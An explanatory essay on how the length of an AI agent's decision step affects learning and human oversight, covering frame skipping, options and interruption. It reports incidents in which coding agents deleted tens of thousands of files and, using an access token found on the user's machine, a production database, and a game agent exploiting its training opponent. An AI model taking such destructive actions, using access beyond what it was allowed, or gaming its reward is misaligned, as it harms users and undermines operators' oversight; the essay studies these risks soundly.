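# Decision Step Size and the Safety of AI Agents

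## What an action step is

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action, carrying it out and looking at the result. In a video game, one round of this cycle may last a fraction of a second. A language model working on a computer may spend minutes on a round and in that time run a program that alters thousands of files. Designers have considerable control over how much goes into one round, and this choice affects how easily people can limit the agent, stop it and check its work.

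### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe such an agent with a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical feedback. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) writes it as M = (S, A, R, T, γ). S is the set of states, the situations the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking that action in that state, given as a single number. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters.

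A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting, and it gives each action a probability in each state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

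*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its battery is in one of two states, high or low. The robot can search for cans for a certain period, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat, because somebody then has to rescue it. "Search" counts as one action, although it involves many motor commands, which other parts of the control system handle. The decision-making part can't end a search early if the battery is running down.

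The theory allows this. Sutton and Barto point out that time steps need not match fixed intervals of real time, and that an action can be as small as setting the voltage on a robot's motor or as large as going to graduate school. In an exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions are muscle twitches, movements of the wheel and pedals, torques on the tires, or choices of where to go, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. For someone who only wants a program to learn well, the answer may be whatever works. Safety is a stronger reason to care about the choice, because it affects when new information can still change what the agent does.

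### Where one decision step ends

A decision step is everything an agent commits to before it next gets to observe and choose. A lot may happen during the step, but the agent doesn't observe or choose again until the step ends.

This is a little harder to apply to language models, because they produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token is a choice of sorts. *SeeUPO* (2026) describes two ways of training these models, one that treats every token as an action and one that treats the whole response as an action. However, the model exchanges nothing with its environment between the tokens of a turn. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a complete turn as a single "macro action". A turn might be a search query, a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to outside software such as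 a click or a shell command. In the formal model of *CAPO* (2026), the environment also advances once per complete action.

Ren and colleagues prove that the two descriptions give the same total reward for a task, provided that there is no discounting (γ = 1) and that rewards and stopping rules are identical. They also trained an agent alongside a critic, a model that repeatedly estimates how well the task will turn out, and measured where the critic's estimates changed. Over 2,048 attempts by one search agent, about eight turns each, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's estimates within an attempt. This comes from a single training run, so the exact figure may not carry over to other agents. The result fits the idea that the turn is the unit that matters, since the large changes in the estimates came mostly between turns, after the environment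 had responded. Partway through writing a command, a model can still finish it differently, but it has received no new information about the environment since it began.

The agent also gets incomplete information at each boundary. For this reason, *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only a partial description of the true state. For instance, a directory listing gives file names and sizes but usually doesn't show which running programs still need a file. Observing more often helps only to the extent that it reveals information that would change the agent's decision.

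### Grouping basic steps into longer ones

Suppose that an agent observes the world only at every d-th basic step, and in between carries out the same action a, d times in a row. Write this longer action as a^d. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues study this arrangement under the name of frame skipping, which comes from video games, and show that it amounts to acting in a new decision process:

M_d = (S, A_d, R_d, T_d, γ^d)

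The states stay as they were. The actions are now the repeated ones, a^d for each a in A. To get the new transition probabilities, apply the old ones d times over: if T^a is the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, its counterpart in M_d is (T^a)^d. The reward for one long step adds up the rewards inside it, each discounted according to when it arrives:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(d−1)r_(d−1)

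The next long step begins d basic steps later, which is why its discount is γ^d. For d = 3 the regrouping looks like this:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂) + γ³(r₃ + γr₄ + γ²r₅) + …

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove that if the agent's behavior at each basic step is fixed and an observer samples it only at every d-th step, the value of every state does not change, because it is the same sum either way. They use 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, as an informal measure of how many steps ahead still matter. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps. With d = 10, the discount per decision becomes 0.99^10, or about 0.904, and the measure falls to about 10.5 decisions. Each decision covers ten basic steps, so the agent looks about as far ahead in time as before but chooses a tenth as often.

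Repeating one action for d time steps limits the agent's choices. With four basic actions and d = 10, the agent has only four choices to compare, whereas it would have 4^10 = 1,048,576 if it could plan any sequence of ten actions. Under either scheme, it may be unable to match the best policy that reacts at every step. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues warn that one unwarranted repetition "could be catastrophic" in some tasks, although skipping frames often helps a program to learn. Repetition is the simplest way to build long steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave a general treatment of courses of action that vary in length, which they called options.

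By definition, M_d keeps the sum of the rewards the agent collects during each long step, but only the states at the step's start and end. If the designers attached a negative reward to some harm, it therefore still counts wherever it occurs in the step. But if they forgot to, and the world has returned to its earlier state by the end of the step, M_d contains no sign that the harm happened.

### An agent with a full disk

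A user might ask an agent to free 20 GB on a server where one folder holds 1,000 old log files of 20 MB each. The agent could list the folder, then inspect and delete one file at a time. This would take 2,001 decision steps and, at five seconds per step, nearly three hours. The agent could instead write and run a script that deletes everything in the folder older than 30 days, which would take one decision step and perhaps ten seconds.

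If the 30-day rule was right, both methods leave the disk in the same condition. But suppose one of the files is somebody's only copy of last year's accounts. An agent working file by file opens it before deleting it and may notice, whereas an agent that runs the script finds out afterwards, if at all. A careful script can include useful checks, such as skipping any file that another program has open, but the agent has to think of them beforehand, and nothing the script reads reaches the model until the script returns its output.

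TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* relays a developer's account, from a since-deleted Reddit post, that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds in September 2026. The agent had been rebuilding a testing environment. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, it mistook junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, for ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, traces the deletions to a clean-up script that the agent had written itself. If the account is accurate, a single mistaken assumption about folders led to the deletion of tens of thousands of files before the model had another turn. Smaller steps would have given the agent chances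 to catch the mistake, but it might well have misread the junctions again.

### Four things called granularity

People who call an agent's actions "fine-grained" or "coarse" can mean at least four things.

One measure of step size is the decision interval, the clock time that a decision step takes. In *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis and Sutton (2024) stress that physical systems keep moving while the agent decides, although much of the theory assumes that the environment waits. They trained a simulated motor controller at target intervals of 40, 80 and 120 milliseconds. Their discount was 0.25 per second, or about 0.95 per step at the shortest interval and 0.85 at the longest. They also made about one step in a hundred last around a full second to imitate a communication failure, which can lengthen a decision interval without anybody having chosen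 a bigger action.

Another is the number of operations that the agent runs open-loop, meaning without using what it could observe along the way. The disk-clearing script has a thousand. People can also mean the size of the effect, or how much the world changes. Finally, they can mean numerical precision. For example, a controller may set a motor's voltage to the nearest tenth of a volt or the nearest thousandth, and send a new command every 40 milliseconds in both cases.

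None of these fixes the others. The entries below are illustrative, apart from the deleted database.

| Action | Time taken | Operations | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One motor command | 40 milliseconds | 1 | An arm moves slightly |
| Script that reads 1,000 log files | Seconds | 1,000 | None |
| Copying a large backup | An hour | 1 | One more file |
| Deleting a company's database | 9 seconds | 1 | A 30-hour outage |

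In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with its backups, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a single deletion command. Railway later recovered the data, and the backups had only appeared to be missing. Limits on time, number of operations or precision would not have stopped the deletion, because it took seconds, used one command and specified the storage volume by its unique identifier.

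### When the agent decides and when others can act

Deployed agents observe, choose actions, receive rewards and are supervised at different times. In a textbook MDP, the first three happen within a single time step, and it is natural to assume that supervision does too.

Rewards are the simplest case. Ren and colleagues give their agent one reward at the end of a task and zero at every earlier turn. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes a set-up that gives a reward at the end of each command. An agent that takes eight turns would receive one reward in the first system and eight in the second, even though it has the same decisions to make in both.

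The number of reviews can also differ from the number of decision steps. In the agent software that Anthropic documents for developers, the model may request several tools in one turn, and the software runs them and returns the results together for the next decision. Developers can attach hooks, small programs that inspect a tool call before it runs and can block it, so one decision step may contain several points of review. One review can also cover many actions. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a feature that lets the model write code that calls many tools without returning to the model after each call. In the disk example, a hook that checks shell commands would inspect 1,000 deletions if the agent works file by file, but only one piece of code if it writes the script.

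An operator who sees the script running can also kill it after 300 deletions, well before the model has another turn, though those 300 files are gone. The PocketOS deletion left no time to intervene. Railway's programming interface carried out the command at once and offered no undo, while its web dashboard held the same action for 48 hours, as Abdelwahab explains. Railway has since added the delay to the interface. The agent's decision would have been equally large by either route, but the dashboard would have delayed the commit point, which is the moment when an operation's effect becomes lasting or visible to others.

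For the agent with the full disk, the safety of its step size comes down to four questions:

- If designers subtract an impact penalty from the reward whenever the agent changes the world, does one script cost the agent as much as a thousand separate deletions?
- Once somebody decides to stop the agent, how much more will it do?
- How often can a person or another model check the work and still see enough to catch a mistake?
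- Does training encourage reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not want, through a single action or through a series of actions that each look harmless?

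## Frame skipping and control frequency in reinforcement learning

Designers mostly choose the length of a decision step for reasons that have little to do with safety. An agent that decides less often needs less computing power and may also learn faster. Atari 2600 games, for example, run at sixty frames a second, but researchers usually train agents to choose a new action only every few frames. Steps that are too long prevent the agent from reacting in time, and steps that are too short make it hard to work out which actions made a difference. Researchers have studied both problems in games and simulated robots, but most measured reward rather than safety.

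### The price of inertia

Holding a steering wheel still for an extra tenth of a second rarely matters on a straight road, but it can matter a great deal on a mountain pass. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues put a number on this, which they call the price of inertia. Write Q*(s, a) for the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Write Q*(s, a²) for the same total if the agent has to take a twice before it may choose again. The price of inertia is the largest difference between the two, over all states and actions:

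Δ = max [Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, a²)]

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world where the agent can undo any move with a single action, Δ is at most four times the largest single-step reward, however long the task lasts. The proof doesn't cover worlds with irreversible moves, where repeating an action once too often may prevent the agent from earning any further reward.

The same reasoning extends to longer steps. An agent that has to take each action d times in a row makes d − 1 forced repetitions, which cost it at most Δ(1 + γ + … + γ^(d−2)). It may pay this again at every later decision, each time discounted by a further factor of γ^d. Added up, the value that the agent gives up in any state is at most

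Δ(1 − γ^(d−1)) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^d))

With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1, the bound is 0 at d = 1, about 50 at d = 2 and about 75 at d = 4. These values are roughly proportional to the share of basic steps on which the agent has no choice, which is zero, one half and three quarters, respectively. As d grows, the bound approaches 100, which is equivalent to losing one unit of reward on every step of an effective horizon of roughly 100 steps.

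For every d of 2 or more, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues construct an environment in which the loss is exactly this large, so a tighter bound would require more assumptions about the task. They expect the loss to be smaller in practice. Δ comes from the single worst combination of state and action, and an agent may rarely or never be in that state. Δ also excludes damage that doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so a low price of inertia doesn't show that repeating actions is safe.

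### Why fewer decisions can still help

An agent that knew the true value of every action would gain no reward from longer steps, but a learning agent has only estimates. If each estimate is within ε of the true value and the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate, it can make a small mistake at every decision. These mistakes can add up to a loss of 2εγ/(1 − γ), or 198ε when γ = 0.99.

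With longer steps, the agent has fewer decisions to get wrong. At d = 4, its effective horizon falls from 100 decisions to about 25. If ε is the error in the agent's estimates for the long steps, the largest loss from bad estimates falls to 2εγ^d/(1 − γ^d), or about 49ε. The trade-off theorem of Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues adds this loss to the loss from repetition. The table gives both losses for Δ = 1 and ε = 1.

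| Basic steps per decision (d) | Effective horizon, in decisions | Largest loss from repetition | Largest loss from bad estimates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 198 | 198 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 99 | 149 |
| 4 | 25 | 75 | 49 | 124 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 19 | 109 |

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues infer that a middling d is likely to be best, but the bound doesn't show this by itself. The sum in the table keeps falling toward 100 as d grows. With ε = 0.1 it would rise instead, from about 20 at d = 1 to about 92 at d = 10. In general the sum equals

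Δ/(1 − γ) + (2ε − Δ/γ) · γ^d/(1 − γ^d)

For a fixed ε, this quantity moves in only one direction as d grows, depending on whether 2ε is larger than Δ/γ. The published theorem bounds the error relative to the values of basic steps. That bound is looser, but it is also smallest at one end of the range of d. The theorem does support the narrower conclusion that long steps suit an agent with poor estimates in a forgiving environment. This is a little awkward for safety, because people would also want to check such an agent often.

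### A grid with pits, a swinging arm and a soccer defender

The evidence for an intermediate d comes from experiments. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues built a grid world in which the agent must reach a goal while avoiding walls and pits. The agent loses one point per move and more for entering a pit, and a random move replaces about one in seven of its moves. They varied the pit penalty to set the price of inertia to 2.13, 10.12 or 55.26, and calculated the best possible policy for each step length d. At all three settings, the agent's highest achievable reward fell as d grew. The best routes for d = 1 and d = 3 differed mostly around the pits, which are harder to avoid when every move is three cells long.

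The result changed when the agent had to learn the task. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues used Q-learning, a method that updates estimates of action values from experience, and handicapped the agent by making random pairs of neighboring cells share their estimates. After 6,000 episodes, the agents with d above 1 did best. Of their experiments, this one is the closest to a safety test because it has pits, but the score is still total reward, so an agent could make up for an extra fall by reaching the goal sooner.

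Acrobot is a standard test in which a program swings a two-link arm until its tip rises above a given height. The program normally chooses among three torques five times a second and loses a point each time. After 8,000 episodes, the best agents used d = 3, which means they held each torque for three steps and chose again every 0.6 seconds. A second learning method also did best at d = 3. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues tested whether discounting future rewards could provide the same benefit by itself. Lowering the discount factor γ from 1 to 0.99 shortened episodes by 11.8 steps, but keeping γ at 1 and setting d = 5 shortened them more.

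Their largest effect came from simulated soccer, where they trained one defender to work with a ready-made goalkeeper against two attackers. The defender could mark a player, go to the ball, narrow the angle to the goal or defend the goal. It received a single reward at the end of an episode if the attackers had not scored. At d = 1, an episode takes about 100 decisions, and the defender learned to play only slightly better than at random. At d = 32, it outperformed a defender from Helios, the team that won RoboCup in 2010 and 2012. This is partly because a defender who changes plans at random every moment never carries one out. Random play kept the attackers from scoring in 10% of episodes at d = 1 and 15% at d = 128.

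### Atari games

The best step length varies widely between tasks. In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) evolved neural networks to play six games with skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180 frames, where 0 means a decision at every frame. They ran each setting five times for 200 generations and averaged the results.

In Seaquest, a submarine game, the best agents skipped 180 frames, or three seconds, between decisions. Agents for Space Invaders and Beam Rider did best skipping 60. Pong and Breakout needed short skips because the player has to place a paddle precisely in the ball's path. In Breakout, agents that skipped 180 frames always scored 0.

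Later writers have sometimes given a much lower limit for frame skip in Breakout. In *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016) cite Braylan and colleagues for the claim that skips such as 30 are disastrous in that game, and did not test 30 for this reason. Braylan and colleagues didn't test 30 either, so although it may well be too long for Breakout, neither experiment shows this.

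Sygnowski and Michalewski tested longer steps in Seaquest with two networks that read the console's memory. When the frame skip increased from 4 to 30, the smaller network's best score rose from 1,360 to 2,093, while the larger network's fell from 2,680 to 2,044. This fits the idea that long steps mainly compensate for weak learning, but scores varied so much during training that the difference between the networks may be partly luck.

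A three-second blind spot sounds dangerous, and the Seaquest result doesn't show that it's safe. The worst episodes matter more for safety, but Braylan and colleagues scored each run by the best episode that any of its agents had played so far. An agent that usually crashed but once did very well would look excellent by this measure.

### When steps are too short

Shorter steps make it harder for an agent to learn which action to choose, so it may do worse even though it could always choose the same action again. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) shows why learning becomes harder.

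Let h be the decision interval. In that time the agent collects a reward of about r(s, a)h, where r is now the reward per second. If action a changes the state at a rate F(s, a), the agent ends up in state s + F(s, a)h and follows its usual policy from there. The value of the action is therefore

Q(s, a) ≈ r(s, a)h + γ^h V(s + F(s, a)h)

For a small h, the last term is close to V(s) plus the slope of V, written V′(s), times the distance moved. V(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out when we compare two actions, a and b:

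Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ≈ h · [r(s, a) − r(s, b) + V′(s)(F(s, a) − F(s, b))]

The expression in brackets doesn't depend on the interval h, so the difference between the actions' values, called the action gap, shrinks in proportion to h, while the values themselves stay about the same size. Suppose the expression equals 2 and the agent's estimates are off by 0.05. With an interval of 0.1 seconds, the gap is 0.2 and the agent can tell which action is better. With an interval of a millisecond, the gap is only 0.002, which is too small to detect given the error.

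In the limit of continuous time, all actions in a given state have the same value, so Q-learning cannot learn which is best. With short steps, a wrong choice does almost no harm but is also very hard to detect. This argument assumes that the value function V changes smoothly with the state, and Tallec and colleagues point out that it fails at some boundaries. For example, when a pendulum has barely enough speed to swing upright, or slightly too little, even a very brief push can decide whether it gets there. A point of no return is a boundary of the same kind, so even a short action there can have a large effect.

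Very short steps also make it harder to discover anything new. Learning agents usually explore by trying random actions, and over many tiny steps these cancel out. Park, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, describe an agent that moves left or right for two seconds, always at a speed of 1, and receives a reward only if it ends up at least 1 away from where it began. If it picks a random direction every half second, it succeeds 62.5% of the time. With 20 decisions in the two seconds, the chance falls to about 4%, and with 100 decisions it is less than one in a million.

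Park and colleagues also examine policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of first estimating the value of every action. They prove that in environments with some randomness, the variance of these adjustments grows without limit as the interval shrinks. Halving the interval doubles their lower bound on the variance.

Rapid random actions can damage a real robot. In *ACERAC*, Łyskawa and Wawrzyński (2021) explain that such actions shake the machine, waste energy and may require its motors to change their output faster than they can. Simulated benchmarks typically run at 20 to 60 decisions a second, while controllers for real robots often run at 200 to 500, so an exploration method that looks harmless in simulation may be unsuitable for a real robot. Łyskawa and Wawrzyński make each random disturbance resemble the one before it, so that the robot tries a smooth movement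 over several steps. Their method beat four others in most of their tests with simulated walking robots.

### Rescaled advantages and adaptive repetition

Leemon Baird proposed a remedy for the shrinking action gap in 1994. Instead of learning Q directly, the agent learns the value of the state and, separately, the advantage of each action divided by the interval:

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / h

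The advantage shrinks in proportion to h, so dividing it by h keeps it large enough for the agent to learn. Tallec and colleagues built this scaling into deep neural networks and also adjusted the learning rate and random exploration to the interval. On a pendulum and two simulated walking robots, their method worked reasonably well at every interval they tried. The standard method they compared it with became erratic or got worse at short intervals on several tasks. On a simulated running robot, however, their method's performance still depended on the interval, and results on a task called Cartpole were too noisy to interpret.

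Rescaling is harder for agents that predict the full distribution of possible rewards, which designers might want if they care about rare disasters as well as averages. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) proves that in random environments, the differences between actions' average rewards shrink in proportion to the decision interval, while the differences between their reward distributions can shrink with its square root. If the interval becomes 100 times shorter, the gap between averages becomes 100 times smaller but the gap between distributions may become only 10 times smaller, so dividing by the same factor can't correct both. The paper introduces a separate scaling for the distributions, which produced better decisions at high frequencies than existing methods in simulated option trading.

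Another approach is to keep the basic steps short and let the agent decide how long to continue each action. In FiGAR, a method from 2017, the agent chooses an action together with a number of repetitions. *Adaptive Action Duration with Contextual Bandits for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simpler learning method, the contextual bandit, to choose the duration from the current state. This flexibility doesn't always help. When Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues let their soccer defender choose its repetitions within an episode, it did clearly worse than with d fixed at 32. A program that picked one d for each episode worked better, and it quickly settled on 31.

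Choosing a duration in advance also has a weakness, because the agent can't stop early if something unexpected happens. Park and colleagues describe a case in which an alarm goes off at a random time and the agent has to respond within a short deadline. An agent that commits to durations has to keep every one shorter than the deadline, even though the alarm goes off only once.

In their alternative, the agent chooses an action and a distance. It repeats the action until the state has moved more than that distance from where it was when the action began, then chooses again. The alarm changes the state, so it ends the repetition immediately. When Park and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pendulum, it learned to choose large distances at low speed and small ones at high speed, when it had less time to correct a mistake. In most of their tests with random shoves and other disturbances,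 choosing distances earned more reward than choosing durations.

The "safe" in the paper's title refers to this safe region, where the agent may keep repeating its action. Nobody has checked the region for hazards, and the agent learns its size from reward alone. The method could still help with safety because it monitors the state at every basic step and can interrupt a long action. However, this requires the sensors to keep running between decisions, which loses some of the savings that made frame skipping attractive.

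### Recent experiments

Experiments from 2026 confirm that long steps can earn high scores, but one of them gives a reason to distrust the scores. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) trained agents to play Street Fighter II, which also runs at 60 frames a second, against a scripted opponent. They tested the agents in 100 games against that opponent and 20 games against each of eleven new characters. The last column averages the results for the eleven characters.

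| Frames per decision | Wins against the training opponent | Wins against new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 14% |
| 8 | 89% | 11% |
| 16 | 100% | 7% |
| 60 | 100% | 10% |
| Random, from 4 to 16 | 80% | 33% |
| Chosen by the agent, from 4 to 16 | 83% | 25% |

An agent that made one decision per second won every game against the opponent it had trained against. Nguyen and colleagues found that an agent that chose its own step durations mostly repeated the same few moves, which the scripted opponent could not counter. It preferred long steps even when it was close to its opponent or nearly beaten. They argue that long steps make such a strategy easier to find, because the agent tries each move for longer and has fewer decisions to sort through.

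The results for new opponents only partly fit this. Agents with long fixed steps did badly, but agents with short ones did too, so long steps can't be the whole cause. Agents trained with random durations did best, perhaps because tricks that depend on exact timing work less reliably for them. Braylan and colleagues mention the opposite danger, that very short steps allow tricks that depend on superhuman reflexes. Step length seems to affect which tricks an agent finds, but neither very short nor very long steps rule them out.

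*SpeedTuning* (2026) comes closer to measuring safety, because it reports how often a robot completed its task as well as how fast. The robot already knew how to do the task, and a second program adjusted its speed. The robot sped up more when this program made a decision every 5 steps but succeeded more often when it decided every 25, so the researchers chose 10 as a compromise. With the longer interval, the robot also moved less aggressively, which could explain its higher success rate by itself, so the result doesn't show that slower reactions made the robot more reliable.

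The best interval for learning a policy may differ from the best one for using it. Jia, Ouyang and Zhang (2025), in *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that draw a random action from their policy and hold it until the next decision. They prove that, in sufficiently smooth systems, the error this causes in the expected reward shrinks in proportion to the interval. An agent therefore follows such a policy more closely with shorter steps, even if they make the policy harder to learn. In experiments with repeated actions, however, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues always found it more effective to use the same d for learning and for use.

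### Broken safety limits

Few of these experiments set a limit the agent must not exceed and count how often it does. Research on safe control studies such limits more directly. *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle with a maximum speed and a controller that acts 100 times a second. One setting determines how strongly the controller prioritizes safety over performance. When the researchers set it to 0.1, the vehicle exceeded its maximum speed because the controller could not act often enough. When they set it to 50, the vehicle's acceleration swung back and forth near the limit as the controller switched rapidly between prioritizing safety and performance.

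A vehicle that accelerates at 3 meters per second squared gains 0.03 meters per second between commands sent at 100 Hz. With one command per second, it gains 3 meters per second, or nearly 11 kilometers per hour. A controller with longer steps therefore has to start slowing the vehicle earlier and account for how much the speed could change before the next command.

An agent may have to learn that knowledge. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) studies a controller with a safety filter, which alters commands that could lead to a violation. If the controller's model of the system is too uncertain, the filter may find no command that it can certify as safe, and the controller must then gather more data. The researchers simulated cruise control and a four-rotor drone from 100 safe starting points, at several sampling frequencies. Commands chosen to get the filter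 working again did better than random ones. If hardware limits how often a system can take measurements, the researchers recommend making a particular effort to update the model as fast as possible.

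## Options, macro-actions and action chunks

An agent that skips frames repeats one action for a set time, whatever happens meanwhile. Most useful activities are less regular. Someone opening a door makes several different movements, keeps watching the handle, and stops when the door is open. Researchers have formal descriptions of steps that combine several actions. These steps vary in length, and only some respond to events along the way.

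### What an option consists of

Sutton and colleagues (1999) define an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The inner policy π chooses basic actions while the option runs, and β(s) is the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in state s. For example, an option for opening doors might be available wherever there is a door. Under its inner policy, the agent would reach for the handle, grasp it and turn it, and β would be 1 once the door is open. A basic action counts as an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose from a list containing both basic actions and longer options.

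The ending rule can stop an option when it succeeds or when something goes wrong. For example, it can end an arm movement if something unexpected takes the arm outside the range its controller can handle. A time limit is slightly harder to express, because β then has to depend on how long the option has been running as well as on the current state.

Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses only among options, and follows each one to its end, is acting in a semi-Markov decision process. This is an MDP in which actions can take different amounts of time. To plan in it, the agent needs to predict the reward it will collect during an option o and where the option will end. The reward is the same discounted sum as under frame skipping, except that the number of steps, k, can vary. The other prediction combines where the option ends with how long it takes:

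p(s, o, s′) = Σ γ^k · P(o ends in s′ after k steps)

The sum runs over all possible durations k. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and an option is equally likely to end at the door after two steps or four. Then p is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.73. As with frame skipping, neither prediction reflects harm that leaves the reward and the final state unchanged.

Planning with options can be much faster. Sutton and colleagues built a grid of four rooms, with options that take the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two exits. When the goal was in a doorway, two rounds of planning were enough to find a good route from every cell. With one-cell moves, accurate values spread by only one cell per round. But an agent with only these options couldn't plan a route to a goal in the middle of a room, so it needed the one-cell moves too.

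### A person in the robot's path

A macro-action is a fixed sequence of basic actions that the agent chooses as a single action. Suppose a robot has to cross a five-meter room to reach a door. It moves at one meter per second and can observe and act ten times a second, so the crossing takes 50 basic steps. After two seconds, a person steps into its path one meter ahead.

If the robot is carrying out a macro-action of 50 forward commands, it drives on and reaches the person a second later, because nothing its camera records affects the commands. If the robot is following an option, its inner policy receives a new observation within a tenth of a second and can brake or steer around the person. *The Option-Critic Architecture*, discussed below, makes the same distinction between open-loop macro-actions and closed-loop options.

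Observing helps only if the inner policy contains a suitable response. A policy that steers by the robot's position on a map would hit the person just as the macro-action does. Even a policy that avoids people well still heads for the door. If the person has come to ask for help, or is carrying a tray through the same door, it might be better to wait or go elsewhere, but the robot doesn't compare these alternatives until the option ends. A designer could make β equal to 1 whenever somebody is within two meters, so that the robot has to choose again, but this works only for events that the designer thought of.

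### Breaking off an option early

The agent can also reconsider its option at every basic step and abandon it if something else looks better. Sutton and colleagues prove that this never lowers the expected reward, under certain conditions. Let μ be the agent's policy for choosing options. Q^μ(s, o) is the value of continuing with option o in state s until it ends and then following μ. V^μ(s) is the value of using μ to choose again right away. Now let the agent make the same choices as before but end an option early wherever

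Q^μ(s, o) < V^μ(s)

By the theorem, the resulting policy μ′ satisfies V^μ′(s) ≥ V^μ(s) in every state s. The inequality is strict if an agent starting from s has some chance of interrupting an option.

To see why, consider an agent that may interrupt only its first option and follows μ after that. Until the interruption, it acts as it would have without one. When it interrupts, its expected return from that state rises from Q^μ(s, o) to V^μ(s). Allowing one interruption therefore can't reduce the overall expected return, and the same argument applies to each later option.

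The theorem holds for any MDP and any set of options, even if the agent doesn't take every opportunity to interrupt. But it requires the true values of Q^μ and V^μ, and a learning agent has only estimates. If the agent overestimates the alternatives to its current task, it may keep dropping tasks half-finished, like the soccer defender that changed plans at every step. The formal model also assumes that switching carries no penalty, which is often untrue on a real machine. And the theorem covers only expected reward, which interruptions could raise while making a rare accident more likely.

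In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent crosses an open space using options that each lead to one of seven landmarks. It takes 600 steps to reach the goal if it follows each option to its end. If it can interrupt options, it takes 474, because it turns toward the next landmark before reaching the current one. The best possible route takes 425.

"Better" here refers to the agent's own reward, which in this example depends only on time. If engineers had placed the landmarks to keep a robot away from a staircase, cutting the corners would take it closer to the stairs, and this would still be an improvement in the theorem's sense. In the crossing example, a robot that loses reward for lateness but not for bumping into people has no reason to interrupt its option when somebody steps out. Interruption lets the robot act on new information sooner, but it doesn't change the robot's goal.

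### How long learned options last

Designers can write options by hand, but they would often prefer the agent to learn them. Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced a widely used method in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016). It learns the inner policies, the ending rules and the choice among options together, all from the reward. To adjust an ending rule, it compares the current option with choosing again:

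A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

If A is negative, the method makes the option more likely to end in that state, and if A is positive, less likely.

Options learned this way tend to get shorter. Longer steps can't raise the highest reward an agent could achieve, so the reward alone gives it no reason to commit to them. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) explains that if V(s) is the value of the best available option, A can never be positive, so the updates can only push options toward ending sooner.

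Options can also grow until they cover the whole task and never end, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes. According to *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020), the training objective tends to suppress a weaker option before the agent has explored it properly, which often leaves one option controlling the whole task. Once an option is the best in every state, its A is zero everywhere, so training does not make it more likely to end. A designer who planned to check the crossing robot each time it finished an option might therefore get 50 checks per crossing or only one. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) lists this as an open problem.

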